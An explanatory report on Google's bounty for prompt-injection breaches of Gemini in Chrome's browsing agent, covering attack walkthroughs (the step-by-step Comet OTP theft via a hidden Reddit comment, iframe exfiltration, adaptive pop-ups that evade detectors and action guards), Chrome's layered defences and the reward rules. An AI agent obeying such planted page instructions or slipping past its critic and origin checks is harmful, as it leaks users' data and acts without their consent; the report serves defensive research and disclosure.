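# Chrome's bug bounty for prompt-injection attacks on Gemini in Chrome

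## What Google announced, and the attack it pays researchers to demonstrate

The Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (Chrome VRP) is Google's bug bounty for its web browser, which pays outsiders who find security flaws and report them to Google. On 8 December 2025, Google said the program would pay up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the security boundaries around Chrome's new AI agent, which is built on Google's Gemini models and clicks, types and navigates for the user. The main threat to such an agent is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or other content change what the model does.

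### The bounty and the agent

Google started the Chrome bounty as an experiment in January 2010, when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, already ran one. Chromium (2010), the open-source project behind Chrome, set the base reward at $500, planned to pay $1,337 for especially severe or clever bugs, and hoped the offer would bring new people to examine its code. Most of the large rewards have since gone to memory corruption, where a malicious page makes the browser write data in the wrong place and, at worst, run the attacker's code. Under the version of its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that applied in early 2025, Google offered up to $250,000 for code that ran outside the sandbox, the low-privilege enclosure in which Chrome handles web content. Google also paid for flaws that allowed fake browser interfaces, leaked user information or let one website reach another's data. It paid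 only for the first usable report of a flaw, and researchers could attack only their own computers.

Gemini in Chrome is Google's AI assistant built into the browser. It summarises pages, answers questions about them and compares what is in several tabs. Google began rolling it out to desktop users in the United States on 18 September 2025. The same day, Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*, previewed a version that would carry out tasks on web pages, such as booking a haircut or ordering the week's groceries. Google released that version, called "auto browse", on 28 January 2026 as a preview for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers (SiliconANGLE, *Google lets the browser take control*, 2026). According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, testers had used it to schedule appointments, file expense reports and check whether their bills were paid. With the user's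 permission, it can also sign in to sites through Google's password manager.

Google has rolled out the Gemini in Chrome assistant faster than its auto browse agent. The assistant reached Latin America, the Middle East and Africa in June 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*) and British desktops in July (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*). Auto browse came to desktops in India in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). Accounts differ slightly on when it reached Android phones. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, described a rollout across the United States in August, while McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, puts the Android release in May. On 3 December 2026 Google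 extended auto browse to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India, although it sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories.

### Indirect prompt injection

A large language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it is working on as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from other content. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, a recruiter's screening tool may therefore approve them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives this example and dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022.

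The CV trick is *indirect* because the applicant never touches the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the malicious prompt, usually to get a chatbot to say something its maker forbids. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and may see nothing odd on the page. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described this form of the attack early on and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and applications built for the purpose.

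A demonstration from August 2025 makes clear what the attack can do once the model controls a browser. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described a test of Comet, the AI browser of the company Perplexity. (They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing an agent of its own.) Their attack began with a comment on the discussion site Reddit, its instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. It ran like this:

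1. The user opened the Reddit page and clicked the button that asks Comet for a summary.
2. The agent read the hidden comment, went to the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
3. It started a new login with that address, which made Perplexity send a one-time password.
4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
5. It posted the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the account.

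The user did nothing after the click in the first step. Perplexity's initial fix was incomplete, and Chaikin and Sahib added after publication that the company still had not fully blocked this kind of attack.

### Why a logged-in browser raises the stakes

The Comet attack needed a browser that was logged in to Gmail, but no flaw in Gmail itself. Most people's browsers are logged in to many services. The same-origin policy normally stops one website from reading another through the browser.

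An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w)).

The page http://www.example.com/dir/page.html has the origin (http, www.example.com, 80), since 80 is the default port for http. Another page in the same folder has the same origin. Changing http to https, dropping the "www" or specifying port 8080 would make the origin different. When a script on one page requests data belonging to another, the browser compares the two origins and refuses unless all three parts match.

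Chrome backs this up with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes. Each process that renders web content may access data from only one site, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*. Chromium's *Site Isolation* says this is meant to limit the damage if an attacker finds a bug that bypasses the same-origin policy.

Both protections restrict what a page's own code can reach, but the agent is separate from that code. It can read one page, keep what it read in its working context, and then type into another page. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) describe an attack that uses this ability. A malicious page embeds a page from the user's bank in an iframe (a section of a page that displays another site, often used for advertisements). Hidden text tells the agent to include the iframe in any summary and to enter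 the summary into a form, which is then automatically submitted to the attacker. The policy still stops the malicious page from reading the bank's page directly, but the agent can read it and copy its contents into the form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in such a browser, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

They carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, which they tested in late January and early February 2026, met the preconditions, so the attack could work there if an injection succeeded. They did not demonstrate a successful injection in Chrome. The bank would have to let other sites embed its page and let its login cookies work there, which narrows this route. The attack can also work in the other direction, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page around it.

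Agentic browsers can let data cross between origins even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six underlying models on both attacks and ordinary requests, and found that this happened frequently in both cases. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box, the agent may copy in private material from an embedded frame.

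### The announcement of 8 December 2025

Google had raised a similar concern before it released auto browse. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) wrote for the Chrome security team that indirect prompt injection was the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. The injected instructions could appear on a malicious site, in an iframe or in a user review, and could lead the agent to start a financial transaction or leak sensitive data. Parker added that an attacker who controlled an unrestricted agent could in effect bypass Site Isolation and steal data from sites the user had logged in to. The Chrome VRP had long paid for reports of Site Isolation bypasses.

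Most of the post describes defences, including limits on which origins the agent may use and a second model that vets the agent's actions. In a short paragraph near the end, Google offers up to $20,000 to people who demonstrate breaches of the system's security boundaries, and says it has updated the bounty program's guidelines "to clarify how external researchers can focus on agentic capabilities in Chrome."

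Google was clarifying the rules of an existing program. The Hacker News, a security news site, reasonably presented the money as a further incentive for researchers, but under the older rules any security bug in Chrome could already qualify, and Google generally offered full rewards even for bugs in features it had not yet launched. The rule about unlaunched features mattered here because Parker still called the agentic capabilities "upcoming" and the public preview was seven weeks away.

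Still, the older rules probably needed clarifying. They concerned flaws in the browser's software, and it wasn't obvious whether a model's vulnerability to prompt injection counted as one. They also sent bugs in Google's server-side services to a different program, and auto browse, as McNeal notes, is a cloud-based tool. A researcher who had hijacked the agent in 2025 could reasonably have been unsure where to report it.

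### What people have planted on the web so far

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published on 23 April, describes a search for real-world prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Many pages that contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions" are articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered out false positives in three stages. A pattern search picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, Gemini then assessed the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged naturally to the page, and people reviewed what was left.

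Much of what remained was fairly tame. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include extra context or promote their business. Some tried to drive AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious group contained a few attempts to steal data, plus commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed and saw little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published.

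The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Adding two sources that scan for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display.

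Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The models were summarising pages, not operating a browser, so the figures don't give a success rate against Gemini in Chrome.

The low counts are not very reassuring. Both searches started from known phrases, so they would have missed attacks that used new wording, and Google's archive leaves out most social media. Google also expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

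### The warnings from Gartner and the NCSC

Shortly before Google's post, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Thurrott's *Gartner* explains that the firm meant browsers that combine an AI sidebar with the ability to act on web pages, which describes Chrome with auto browse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the firm's concerns besides prompt injection: agents might book the wrong flights, hand credentials to a phishing site or send company data to an AI provider's cloud, and employees might have the agent complete their cybersecurity training. Gartner thought organisations that tolerate little risk might need to keep the block in place for longer. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 objected that blanket bans rarely last, and preferred that companies assess the particular AI service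 behind each browser.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Chrome prepares to deploy AI ‘agents’* suggests that individuals leave the features off or confine them to a separate Chrome profile. A shopping agent needs at least a name, an address and a means of payment, so using one still exposes some personal information.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the most pessimistic assessment on the same day as Google's announcement. The NCSC is backed by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports. The Hacker News and TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New AI Security Aims to Stop Hackers Cold* both wrongly call it a US body.

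Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate so the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way. Parker called the problem an "open challenge" and aimed to make attacks difficult and costly, without promising to eliminate them.

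David C advised developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use conventional software safeguards to limit what the model can then do. He wrote that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

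## The defences that a successful attack must get past

Google designed Chrome's agent assuming, much as David C does, that some injections will succeed, so the browser must also limit what a hijacked agent can do. Parker describes a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic defences. A deterministic check is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, such as comparing a web address with a list, and the wording on a page can't change the result. A probabilistic check relies on a model's judgement, and an attacker can keep rewording an attack until the model gets it wrong. In places Chrome combines the two by having a model draw up a list that code then enforces.

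### Spotlighting and training on known attacks

The Planner, the main Gemini model, reads the user's request and the page's content, then proposes the next action, such as clicking or going to a new address. Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it reads the page. Google tries to reduce this vulnerability with two model-based defences. Spotlighting directs the model to strongly prefer instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks so that it learns not to follow them.

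Some attacks do little to trigger that preference. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups with ordinary text, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, and a button that led to an attacker's page or a file download. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent typed into a fake login form, granted a permission or downloaded the file. Against an undefended agent that used both screenshots and the page's code, the pop-ups succeeded in 89.3% of runs. Adding any of three published warnings to the agent's prompt did not help, and the pop-ups succeeded in 89.4% to 93.7% of runs.

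These rates don't apply to Chrome, because the agent ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a warning in the prompt is a cruder defence than Google's. But a request to sign in again looks like a normal part of using a website, whichever model the agent uses.

### The prompt-injection classifier

While the agent works, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injections. If it detects content deliberately designed to make the model act against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. The classifier runs in parallel with the Planner and supplements Chrome's existing scans for scams aimed at people. It is model-based, and Parker concedes that it can't flag everything.

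A classifier can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and reducing one error often increases the other. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on five kinds of site, using 100 injected pages and 100 clean pages for each kind. None kept both error rates low. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacks but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean pages, depending on the kind of site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the attacks and still flagged between 7% and 39% of the clean pages. Even with a 6% false-alarm rate, an agent that visits ten clean pages during a task has a 46% chance of being interrupted at least once, if errors are independent.

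Retraining a detector on the attacks it missed can increase false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on their own pop-ups, the attacks' success rate fell from 87.0% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The detector had probably learned to recognise pop-ups more than malicious content. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) raises a similar doubt about two earlier detection benchmarks, which did not pair each attacked page with a matching clean one. A detector could therefore score well by picking up on some other difference between the pages. Parker gives no error rates for Google's classifier.

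### The User Alignment Critic

After the Planner proposes an action, the User Alignment Critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, it sends feedback to the Planner, which tries a different plan and can return control to the user if the failures continue. Parker argues that the critic has less context than the Planner but also a simpler task.

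A web page therefore can't pass input to the critic directly, but it can influence the Planner, which proposes the action that the critic judges. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and rules out using models to sanitise data. If that assumption is applied strictly, an attacker who controls part of a page controls the Planner's proposal, and through it the critic's verdict.

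That reading is probably too strict. The guidelines mainly aim to stop malicious data from running code or leaking information between origins, and they permit model output in restricted, safe formats. A yes-or-no verdict is very restricted, but an attacker needs only a yes. How easily they can get one depends on which fields the metadata contains, and Parker doesn't list them. An action type and a destination would leave little room for persuasion, whereas an explanation written by the Planner would leave much more.

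The critic could also approve a harmful action because it looks like part of the task. The closest published comparison is DeAction, a guard that Zhang and colleagues included in their benchmark. It checks each proposed action against the user's task and, unlike Chrome's critic, also receives a screenshot of the page. The researchers ran DeAction on the same small model as the agent and let attackers revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the guard's responses as feedback.

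| Agent's view of the page | No defence, fixed pop-ups | DeAction, fixed pop-ups | DeAction, revised pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and page code | 89.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Screenshot only | 92.0% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

*Share of runs in which the attack succeeded, from Zhang and colleagues.*

With the first kind of agent, DeAction did best on pages that asked for a permission, where revised attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time. It was more likely to reject granting a permission than typing into a form. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, though half of those pages had nothing more suspicious than a cookie banner. A critic built on Gemini should miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms, but Google also has to balance missed attacks against needless vetoes.

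### What Chrome took from the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Parker says that two earlier designs partly inspired the critic. The older is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* as a way to build assistants despite prompt injection. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

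Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a label, VAR1. The quarantined model summarises VAR1, and the controller stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display VAR2. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, so any instructions hidden in the email reach only the quarantined model, which cannot act on them.

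Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sound plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

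The researchers' system, CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), closes the gap by tracking data. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs the plan while recording which values were derived from which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later proposal that builds on CaMeL, each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks whether the address is trusted and can ask the user for approval if it isn't. This check is deterministic, but someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions.

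The most important difference between Chrome and both designs is that Chrome's Planner reads untrusted pages. This is probably because an agent on an unfamiliar website can't choose what to click until it has seen the page. Chrome still has an isolated model, but uses it to check actions, whereas the earlier designs used it to plan them. CaMeL checks actions with code that tracks where each value came from. In the example of Bob's document, Chrome's critic might approve an email because it matches the user's request, unless the metadata revealed that the address was suspect.

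### Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's nearest equivalent to CaMeL's data tracking works on whole origins. For each task, the design keeps two lists. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe added to a shopping basket, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocer read-writable. Writing R for the first list and W for the second, the agent can carry data from origin *a* to origin *b* only if

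*a* ∈ R ∪ W and *b* ∈ W.

The lists keep the agent from accessing origins outside the task, though they don't stop leaks between two origins that both belong to it. Chrome doesn't show the model the content of an iframe whose origin is on neither list. This protects the agent from instructions in an unrelated advertisement, and it protects a bank page embedded in a malicious site.

A gating function, which also receives no untrusted web content, decides which origins are relevant. A variant of the User Alignment Critic makes that decision when the Planner tries to visit a new origin or when a page navigates elsewhere by itself. So the choice of origins is at least partly model-based, while the browser can enforce the resulting lists with code. A separate, deterministic check restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because an attacker could otherwise have the agent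 put stolen data in the address.

Google released these defences in stages. Parker says the initial version tracked only the read-writable set. That limits where a hijacked agent can click and type, but the plan to hide unrelated iframes depends on controlling what the agent can read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's iframe attack suggests that the gap was real, because it requires an agent that can read an embedded page from another origin, and Chrome met this and the attack's other preconditions. Google acknowledged their report. Auto browse was just rolling out when they ran their tests, so their finding may apply to the Gemini assistant and not to the agent.

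Controlling what an agent can read matters even without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser, for a harmless summary, its agent copied private data out of an embedded frame in every trial.

They then built a more precise defence, SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data with its origin, passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from that data, and asks the user before the agent writes the data to a different origin. Violations on their benchmark fell to zero, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. SOPGuard isn't fully deterministic either, since the agent works out which data a summary came from. In tests without attacks, the two stronger models did this well, scoring at least 0.955 for overlap with human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. But users have to approve each legitimate transfer between sites, and a shopping agent may make many.

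### User confirmations

Chrome requires the user's approval before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites. This check is deterministic and uses a list of sites. Chrome also asks before it signs in to a site through Google Password Manager. That check is probably deterministic too, because the browser handles the sign-in and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. However, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that agents in some of the browsers they tested could read masked input, such as passwords that users type themselves.

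Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, and either ask for permission or have the user complete the step. To do this, the system has to recognise, for example, that a particular button places an order. Parker compares this detection to Google's other safety classifiers, so it is at least partly model-based. It is most likely to fail on unusual websites.

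Confirmations also depend on people reading them. Willison predicted in 2023 that users of such assistants would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Chrome limits the number of requests by asking only at important steps. It also keeps a work log where users can follow the agent, pause it or take over, but many people will use the agent so that they don't have to watch it.

### A planted review on a T-shirt page

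Parker illustrates the critic with an agent adding a T-shirt to a basket. Suppose that the user is logged in to the shop, and an attacker has posted a product review that tells the agent to send the user's account data to another website. The full design gives Chrome these chances to stop the attack:

| What the attack needs | What should stop it | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on a page containing the review | The classifier flags the injection and Chrome blocks actions based on it | Model-based |
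| The Planner follows the review | Spotlighting and training favour the user's request | Model-based |
| The agent opens the account page | The critic rejects a step that buying a T-shirt doesn't require | Model-based |
| The agent goes to the attacker's site | The gating function refuses to add the origin | Model-based decision, enforced by the browser |
| The agent puts the data in a web address | The URL check rejects an address that isn't known and public | Deterministic |
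| The agent types the data into the attacker's form | The browser refuses because the origin isn't read-writable | Deterministic, once the list is fixed |
| The agent sends the data as a message | Chrome asks the user to confirm | At least partly model-based |

The origin lists don't help at the start, because the review is on the shop's own site and the account page probably is too. A visit to the account page is hard for the critic to classify, since an agent may have good reason to look up a delivery address before paying. The attack becomes much harder when it has to send the data outside the shop's site.

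An attacker could avoid that difficulty if the shop's own site had a public place to post the data. The attack on Comet did this by replying on the same Reddit page that carried the injection. Chrome's origin lists would probably have blocked that attack's earlier visits to Gmail and the Perplexity account, because they were unrelated to summarising a Reddit page. But the user depends almost entirely on models to prevent theft within a single site.

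### Whether the layers add up

Google uses defence in depth to compensate for weaknesses in individual layers, so an attacker who gets past one layer still has to defeat the others. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through when the layers fail independently, but one in ten gets through when they all fail on the same attacks.

Chrome's layers are probably only partly independent of one another. Google built both the Planner and the critic with Gemini, so they may miss the same attacks, but they receive different information, and wording that misleads the Planner never reaches the critic in its original form. The URL check and the list of sensitive sites don't share a model's weaknesses.

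Attackers can also revise their attacks to get past a defence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a detector called SnapGuard cut the success rate of unrevised pop-ups to 15.9% on the agent that used page code, but revised pop-ups succeeded in 80.6% of runs. Across all 11 defences for that kind of agent, revised attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average. Pages refined against one model also worked on two others, so attackers could develop an attack without testing it on their real target.

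Those figures are a poor guide to Chrome's overall resistance. Zhang and colleagues tested each defence alone, and their pop-ups hid the malicious destination from any defence that relied only on a screenshot. Chrome can read a link's destination and is supposed to check a new origin before the agent works there.

Some researchers doubt that any such arrangement can be good enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable when an agent has access to email or banking. Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. This objection applies most strongly to the classifier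 and the critic. It applies less to the origin lists, which limit the damage even after the Planner has been hijacked, provided that the gating function chose the origins well.

### Changes during 2026

*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Google was adjusting the layers in response to real use of auto browse and had built more sets of attacks to test them. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic and the origin limits again, and added that Chrome's browsing history now marks pages the agent visited in the background. Neither source mentions the read-only list, so it isn't clear whether Google has added it.

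Berschadski also set out controls for companies. Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid version for organisations, applies data-loss rules to agents as well as employees, for example to block the transfer of financial data to a public chatbot. An agent also can't open or export data that its user isn't authorised to access. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page says that administrators can switch auto browse off, or allow and block it by web address. Address lists are coarse, but they are deterministic and no model chooses what goes on them. In May 2026, however, the page still said that auto browse was unavailable to managed users.

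Meanwhile, Google was giving agents more to do in the browser. In July it connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, another of its agents, which can, with permission, use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials. Sood (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that sensitive actions still need approval. Chrome's developers have been working on WebMCP, a way for websites to offer agents ready-made tools. According to Chrome's own guidance, as reported by Montti (2026) in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, attackers can manipulate agents through such tools. Parker's design covers tool calls in principle, because it separates those that read from those that write and checks that each one suits the task.

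## What counts as a paid breach, and how much it earns

Google pays for a prompt injection when the hijacked agent causes harm or gets around a protection that should have stopped it, but not when a web page only changes what Gemini writes. Chrome's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) listed no rewards for AI in early 2025, but Google added reward categories for AI features later that year, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

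### The three qualifying outcomes

The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) lists three results of an indirect prompt injection that qualify:

- The agent carries out a rogue action, meaning one that serves the attacker's instructions and not the user's, without asking for confirmation.
- The attacker obtains sensitive data, and the user has no effective opportunity to refuse.
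- The attack bypasses a mitigation that should have stopped it.

If Chrome asks whether to place an order and the user agrees, the attack probably doesn't count as a rogue action, even if hidden text led the agent to the checkout. For data theft, much depends on what "effective" means. A dialog that asks only whether to continue, without mentioning that the user's address is about to go to another site, gives the user little basis for refusing. The closest published standard is in Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, where fake browser interfaces are judged by whether a "reasonable and prudent" user would be misled into a wrong security decision.

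The rule on mitigations is harder to interpret, because every successful attack gets past some mitigation. It probably matters most for protections Google expects to work every time. A clear case would be making the agent open a web address that the deterministic URL check should have rejected. Getting one injection past the classifier would be a weak case, since Google expects the classifier to miss some.

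Parker gives only the $20,000 maximum and refers researchers to the program's rules page. Neither his post nor the press coverage gives a separate amount for each of the three outcomes. The older reward list suggests that most rewards would be well below the maximum. In early 2025 Google offered up to $25,000 for a flaw that disclosed user information, but only for a high-quality report of a high-impact flaw. The maximum was $10,000 for moderate impact and $2,000 for lower impact or a baseline report.

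### What Google doesn't pay for

The AI features section of Chromium's FAQ lists the exclusions. According to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*, these were Google's first dedicated security rules for AI in its browser.

Misleading, misaligned or unsafe output is not a vulnerability under these rules, so the bounty doesn't cover an offensive answer that someone gets by typing a clever prompt. Chrome's AI features have guardrails against such output, but Chromium doesn't treat those guardrails as a security boundary. Users should report such output through the feedback buttons.

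Chrome also treats whatever the user enters as trusted, including text that a malicious site persuaded them to paste. The Chromium project explains that many people copy and paste text and addresses when they use these features. Similarly, Chrome doesn't try to stop users from knowingly running scripts through its developer tools.

Chromium expects page text, images, embedded frames and the wording of a web address to affect the model's output, and doesn't treat this as a security issue unless the researcher can show further harm to a user. The same applies to invisible text. Chrome may remove it or give it less weight, but Chromium considers it impossible to catch every case. This exclusion is reasonable, because paying for hidden text alone would reward researchers for finding endless new ways to hide it.

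The exclusion for links is more debatable. A malicious page may get Gemini to write a link that leaks information if the user clicks it. Chromium doesn't count this as a vulnerability, because the user has to act and web pages can already include their own links. But a page normally can't put the user's private information into its links, whereas an assistant that has read the user's email might. People may also be more willing to click a link from the assistant.

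Chromium accepts reports of prompt injections that cause unintended actions or leak information. It also accepts reports of cross-site scripting in an AI feature, where a page runs its own code inside the feature's interface. The researcher must inject the code through web content, because inserting it with developer tools doesn't demonstrate a vulnerability.

### The proof and the timetable

A report of a harmful injection should include a recording from a fresh session and all the files used in the demonstration. Chromium also asks for the model version and, where possible, a shared copy of the Gemini session. The fresh session is probably meant to rule out an earlier conversation that primed the model to follow the injected instructions.

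Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* adds requirements for all bounty reports. Researchers must attach their test page as a file, because Chromium doesn't accept links to live websites as proof. They also shouldn't run Chrome in a test harness or control it through its debugging protocol. The demonstration should run locally if at all possible. This could be awkward for research on the agent, because Chrome decides where the agent may go partly by web address, so an attack that works on a real shop's domain might fail on a local copy.

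Reproducing the attack may be difficult as well. In early 2025 Google required high-quality reports to be reliably reproducible. That standard suits flaws in code, but a model can respond differently to the same page on different runs. An injection that works one time in ten could harm many people if it appeared on a popular site, but an engineer who tried it three times would have a 73% chance of seeing it fail every time.

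Google pays only for the first actionable report of a flaw it didn't already know about. A report is actionable if it contains enough evidence for engineers to confirm the flaw, such as a test page and steps to reproduce it. Empty reports filed to claim priority don't count, and Chromium may suspend accounts that file them. Under the early 2025 rules, Google could split a reward between two researchers if its engineers used the later, better report to fix the flaw.

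It isn't obvious when two prompt injections are the same flaw, because many differently worded instructions may exploit the same weakness. The early 2025 rules let the reward panel treat closely related reports as one, so a researcher who submits ten wordings of an attack will probably get only one reward.

The panel considers a report once engineers have fixed the flaw. Chromium normally opens the report to the public 14 weeks after the fix. Researchers usually lose the reward if they publish earlier without reasonable notice or sell the flaw to a broker.

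The 14 weeks begin when a flaw is fixed, meaning that the correction has reached Chromium's main code. That definition works well for an error in the browser's origin checks. But Google might respond to a prompt injection by retraining Gemini without changing Chromium, and it isn't clear when the 14 weeks would begin in that case.

### Four hypothetical reports

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and hidden text in a product review makes it add a gift card for the attacker and pay without asking the user to approve. This should qualify as a rogue action without confirmation. The researcher would need to record the whole task from a fresh session and attach the test page. If the recording showed Chrome asking for approval and the researcher clicking "yes", the report would probably fail.

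In another report, a page makes Gemini write a link containing the user's email address, and the attacker receives the address when the user clicks. The exclusion for links applies, so Google probably wouldn't pay. The result would be different if the agent opened the link by itself, because that would be data theft the user had no chance to refuse, and it might also bypass the URL check.

A forum post might promise a discount to anyone who pastes a block of text into Gemini, and that text might make the agent forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. This would be at least as harmful as the gift-card case, but Google wouldn't pay because the user entered the prompt. A researcher could make the attack qualify by getting the agent to read the same text on the page and obey it.

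The hardest case to judge is an injection that makes the agent open the user's webmail during the T-shirt task and read the inbox, without sending any data to the attacker. Webmail has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, so Chrome's origin limits should have kept the agent away. The researcher would have a fair claim to a reward under the rule on mitigations, especially if the attack works repeatedly. Google could object that a model decides which origins are relevant and will sometimes make mistakes. Any reward would probably be well below the maximum.

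### Which program takes which bug

Google had launched a separate bounty for its AI products, the AI VRP, two months before the Chrome announcement. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the program put security flaws and AI-related abuse under one set of rules and reward tables. Google had previously handled the abuse reports through its Abuse VRP.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the AI VRP's scope. The program still pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, but not for making a model produce forbidden content. Google applies much the same distinction in Chrome.

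The AI VRP also covers theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of server-side features and some persistent denial-of-service attacks. Chrome doesn't pay for denial of service, which it treats as a stability problem.

Google divides its AI products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the Gemini apps, the AI features in Search and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the non-core Workspace applications. The last tier contains other AI integrations, "with certain exceptions".

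That last description could cover Gemini in Chrome. However, Chromium directs reports of harmful injections in Chrome's AI features to its own security tracker, so the Chrome VRP is the right place to start. The main kinds of report go to these programs:

| What the researcher found | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| Web content makes Chrome's agent take a harmful action or leak data | Chrome VRP |
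| Web content runs code inside one of Chrome's AI features | Chrome VRP |
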